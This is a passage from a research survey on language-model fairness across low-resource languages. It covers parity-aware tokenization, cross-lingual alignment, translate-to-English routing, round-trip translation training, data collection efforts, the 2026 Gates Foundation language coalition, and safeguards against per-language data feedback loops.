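2. Find the language that needs the most.
3. Join the most frequent pair in that language's text, and apply the new token to every language.
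4. Repeat until the vocabulary is full.

Suppose the sentences average 30 tokens in English, 48 in Hindi and 110 in Odia. The method adds Odia tokens to the vocabulary until Odia sentences need fewer tokens than Hindi ones, then starts adding Hindi tokens. The translated set can be small, and the much larger sample used to count pairs doesn't have to contain translations.

In a test with 30 languages, this cut the Gini coefficient of token counts by 89%, from 0.064 to 0.007, with almost no change in overall compression. The researchers then trained three-billion-parameter models with a compromise version, which chose half its vocabulary the ordinary way and had a coefficient of 0.015. Average accuracy rose in 14 of 22 languages and fell in six, mostly by less than the margin of error. Many of the scores were close to what guessing would produce, so the test could have missed a modest gain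 or loss.

*Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with two others in 11 languages used in Southeast Asia, including English, Chinese and Tamil. MYTE replaces the standard byte codes with codes for meaningful parts of words. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) has no fixed vocabulary and uses a small model to group bytes into longer units. All the language models had about 1.5 billion parameters and trained on the same text.

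| | Ordinary tokenizer | Parity-aware | MYTE | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of token counts | 0.220 | 0.028 | 0.086 | 0.212 |
| Training time (hours on eight GPUs) | 68 | 87 | 300 | 160 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (guessing: 33%) | 40.6% | 40.4% | 42.5% | 36.3% |
| Cause and effect (guessing: 50%) | 61.0% | 58.7% | 54.9% | 53.3% |
| Translation from English (BLEU) | 13.4 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 10.8 |

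The parity-aware tokenizer did the most to even out token counts across languages. For Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai, it used an average of 1.22 times as many tokens as for English, compared with 2.18 times for the ordinary tokenizer. But training a model with it on the same text took 28% longer, and the model did slightly worse on most tests. The model using MYTE translated best but took more than four times as long to train as the one using the ordinary tokenizer.

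BLT was hardly fairer than the ordinary tokenizer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model that groups its bytes was trained on too little text in the smaller languages. Because this model is learned from data, removing the fixed vocabulary didn't remove the bias towards languages with more text. Even a model that processes every byte separately would treat languages unequally, because the same content takes more bytes in some languages than in others.

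About 90% of the sentences in this training text were English, and only 0.01% were Lao. No tokenizer could make up for that, so the experiment is a better test of a fair tokenizer's drawbacks than of how much it could help a language with enough text.

Giving weak languages more of the vocabulary can make the model worse at them. When Meister and colleagues favoured the languages with the least text, Tamil received the largest share of the tokenizer's sample, and the model's prediction error rose more for Tamil than for any other language. They suspect that the model had too little text in these languages to learn what the extra tokens meant.

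Expanding the sample from six languages to all 31 improved prediction in 30 of them and did not measurably worsen it in English. The researchers recommend starting with each language's natural share and checking the results separately for each language.

They also found a way to compare tokenizers before training any language model, which saves compute. Measures such as tokens per word, calculated separately for each language, correctly predicted 89% of the time which of two tokenizers would lead to better average performance. With only one overall figure per measure, the predictions were correct about 74% of the time.

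### Aligning other languages with English

In *DEPART*, models did better in languages that they represented more like English. Alignment training tries to produce this similarity directly, by pulling translations together inside the model. *Rethinking what Matters* (2025) represents each sentence by the average of its words' vectors. A common training loss for an English sentence i and its translation is

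L_i = −log [exp(s_ii / T) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / T)]

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between English sentence i and translation j in the same batch, and T controls how much differences in similarity affect the probabilities. When T is 0.1, the right translation gets a probability of 95% if its similarity is 0.8 and the only wrong translation has a similarity of 0.5. If both similarities are 0.5, the probability is 50%, and training pushes the right pair closer together and the wrong pair apart.

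The method needs sentence pairs, which are scarce in the languages that most need help. Greater similarity also doesn't always improve performance. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) aligned XLM-R on four language pairs, then trained it on ordinary tasks in English. It argues that the changes that align languages may conflict with those a task requires.

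Similar representations across languages may also be a result of good training rather than a cause of good performance. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared Goldfish models, which share no parameters. Their representations of matching sentences became more alike across languages as the training text grew from 5 megabytes to 1,000. If more text produces both similarity and better performance, forcing representations to be similar may not bring the same benefit.

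*AlignX* (2025) reports that alignment mainly helped its lower-resource languages. But the same training step increased "incorrect linguistic output" when a model had to answer in a different language from the question. Aligning languages can apparently make it harder for a model to keep them separate when it writes.

A more basic objection is that alignment to English could import English assumptions. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) calls this danger "cultural erasure". If someone in Chennai asks in Tamil which number to call for an ambulance, a model that treats the question exactly like its English translation might give the American number. The ideal model would share what is true everywhere, such as arithmetic, across languages and keep local knowledge separate, but a loss that pulls every translated pair together doesn't distinguish between them.

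### Translating the question into English

Users and developers can also work around a model's weakness in a language by translating a question into English before the model answers it. *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested when this helps, using a translated version of MMLU in ten languages. The researchers also trained a small program, called a router, to choose between the answer to the original question and the answer to its translation. The table shows some results for DeepSeek-V3.1. The last column counts a question as correct if either answer was right.

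| | Original question | Translated into English | Router's choice | Either answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 84.6% | 85.5% | 86.0% | 91.2% |
| Hindi | 83.1% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 89.1% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 85.3% |
| Sinhala | 72.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.5% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% | 63.7% | 72.8% |
| Korean | 36.1% | 84.8% | 84.9% | 89.5% |

Translation made little difference in German and Hindi but helped a lot in Swahili, Sinhala and Yoruba. It raised accuracy by 9 points overall and by 14 points on the tenth of questions with the worst translations. Those questions were mostly in low-resource languages, where the model handled the original text so badly that even a poor translation helped.

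The Korean result looks like a fault in the test, either in the Korean instructions or in the scoring. Wu and colleagues suggest that Korean is severely underrepresented in training, but Korean has far more text than Swahili, and DeepSeek scored twice as high in Swahili. Excluding Korean lowers translation's average benefit from 9.2 points to 4.9.

The questions were also first written in English, so translating them back partly restores the original wording. Translation could help less with questions first written in Yoruba, especially ones about local customs. In *PluraMath*, translating maths problems into a high-resource language didn't help most models much.

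The router improves results too little to justify the extra computation. It beat translating every question by only 0.6 points on average, and the model has to produce both answers before the router can choose one, which is about twice the work. Translating only in the weakest languages would capture most of the gain. Users would still need a translation of the answer, and none of this improves the model's own ability in Yoruba.

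### Learning from round-trip translation

Translation systems can learn from a round trip into another language and back. Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, used this to train models that already covered about 200 languages:

1. The model translates an English sentence into, say, Wolof in four different ways.
2. It translates each version back into English four times.
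3. A program scores each result by how closely its characters and words match the original English.
4. Training makes the attempts that scored above average more probable.

Within a group of attempts, the training signal for each one is

A = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If four attempts score 60, 50, 40 and 30, their signals are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. The method needs only English text, but it generates 20 translations for every training sentence.

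It improved translation from English in all six languages tested: Central Aymara, Bhojpuri, Dyula, Friulian, Wolof and Russian. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score of a 600-million-parameter model rose from 33.5 to 36.5. The older method of back-translation, which trains on machine translations of real text in the target language, reached 36.2. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, back-translation scored slightly higher, at 38.4 compared with 38.2 for the new method. The new method is therefore most attractive for languages with hardly any text to back-translate.

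A model could leave English words in its Wolof translation and still recover the original perfectly, so a good round trip doesn't guarantee a good translation. To check for this, Attia and Fikri used Goldfish models to measure how much the translations resembled normal text. The translations became more natural in five languages and very slightly less natural in Bhojpuri.

The choice of score matters too. When the researchers replaced their simple character-and-word score with BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, the model learned to score highly while its translations got worse. They also warn that training a model on its own output can reinforce its existing errors.

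### Collecting text and speech

Adding text in a language is the only remedy that directly reduces its shortage of data, and small amounts can be valuable. In the earlier study by Chang, Arnett and colleagues, a few novels' worth of text in a very low-resource language helped about as much as 100 million tokens from similar languages.

Some of this text already exists in scattered collections. For *Goldfish*, Chang and colleagues combined existing datasets, including ones that researchers had gathered for particular languages. In 106 languages, this gave them more text than FineWeb2 contains, which relies on automatic language identification. Combining datasets costs far less than writing or recording new material, but it can't help a language that people have seldom written down.

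One remedy is to record speech. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets for AI* (Pollard, 2026) describes Project Vaani, a Google-funded effort to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India. Local partners make the recordings, which capture dialects as well as standard languages. Another project, Mozilla Data Collective, lets communities share language data on their own terms, whereas companies often take it from the web without their explicit consent. This takes more time than a web crawl, and a community may attach conditions or refuse.

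### The September 2026 commitment

On 21 September 2026, the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank and Masakhane, a group of African language researchers. The coalition aims to let an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages use AI tools "in their own language and voice" within five years.

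The joint statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, lists four areas of work:

- open language data that any developer can use
- tests that track progress towards the goal
- models and applications built from the data
- safe use, with protection for privacy, consent and communities' control of their data

The statement doesn't bind any signatory to anything specific, such as paying a certain sum, releasing a dataset or supporting a particular language, and it sets no penalty for doing nothing. It also doesn't define what counts as being able to use an AI tool. It says AI should work well enough for people to "accomplish what matters to them", but gives no minimum accuracy. Under a loose definition, access to a model that answers in poor Hausa could count towards the 3.4 billion.

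The coalition's rules may become firmer. According to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), the members will work out its structure and governance over the coming year. Pollard reports that a secretariat will track each signatory's commitments and that the foundation may nudge partners to fill gaps. The foundation had committed $1 billion to AI projects in health, education and farming the week before, but that money isn't reserved for language data.

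### Measures against feedback loops

Adding text in a language helps less if the training system uses less of that language when the model performs poorly in it. Some measures to prevent this have stronger evidence than others.

| Measure | What it would prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum share for each language | Adaptive weights falling almost to zero | Direct test in six languages |
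| Reserved places in retrieval | A learned retriever dropping a language's documents | Proposal, with indirect support |
| Labels for machine-made text | Models learning from earlier models' errors | Proposal, with indirect support |
| Separate monitoring of each language | A decline that nobody notices | Recommended, but can't stop a loop alone |

**Minimum shares.** The 2% minimum in *XDoGE* stopped weights from collapsing, though the resulting model was only slightly better than one trained with equal weights. The rule reserved 24% of the mixture, which is manageable with 12 sources but impossible with 200 languages, because their minimums would add up to 400%.

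A minimum share of 0.1% per language would reserve a more manageable 20% of the training data for 200 languages. But in a training run of 10 trillion tokens, each language would get at least 10 billion, and the model would have to go through the 258 million Yoruba tokens in *AfriqueLLM* about 39 times. A sensible rule would therefore also limit how often data is repeated, as UniMax does.

A system like MARGE could use **retrieval quotas**, which would reserve some cross-language links for every language but might pair unrelated documents. The closest evidence comes from Tran and colleagues, whose system searched each language pair separately and improved in all 16 languages, though other features of the system may have caused the improvement.

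If translation tools labelled their output, developers could remove it, give it less weight or train on it before human-written text. Velasco and Roque's Tamil model did well when trained on translated text first and native text last, though they didn't compare this with training on both mixed together without labels.

Even imperfect labels could help. Suppose a language has 90 units of machine-made text and 10 of human text. By the formula given earlier, the drift settles at nine times b, the error that each model adds. If labels let developers remove 80% of the machine-made text, 18 units remain and the drift falls to 1.8 times b. If developers also remove a fifth of the human text by mistake, only eight units of it remain and the drift is 2.25 times b.

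**Monitoring.** Developers can measure the error in every language throughout training instead of only the average. This takes little compute where translated test sentences exist. Checking 2,000 sentences of 50 tokens in 200 languages takes 20 million tokens, so 100 checks would process 2 billion, equal to 0.02% of the tokens in a 10-trillion-token training run. *When the Weakest Language Keeps Moving* found that different languages are weakest at different points in training, which is a reason to check all of them repeatedly.

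To detect a loop, developers would also need to record how much of each language's text the system uses. If Bengali's error rose and its share of the training text then fell, they could train a copy of the model with the old share restored and compare it with the original. A lasting improvement in the copy's Bengali would show that the smaller share had been making the model worse in that language.
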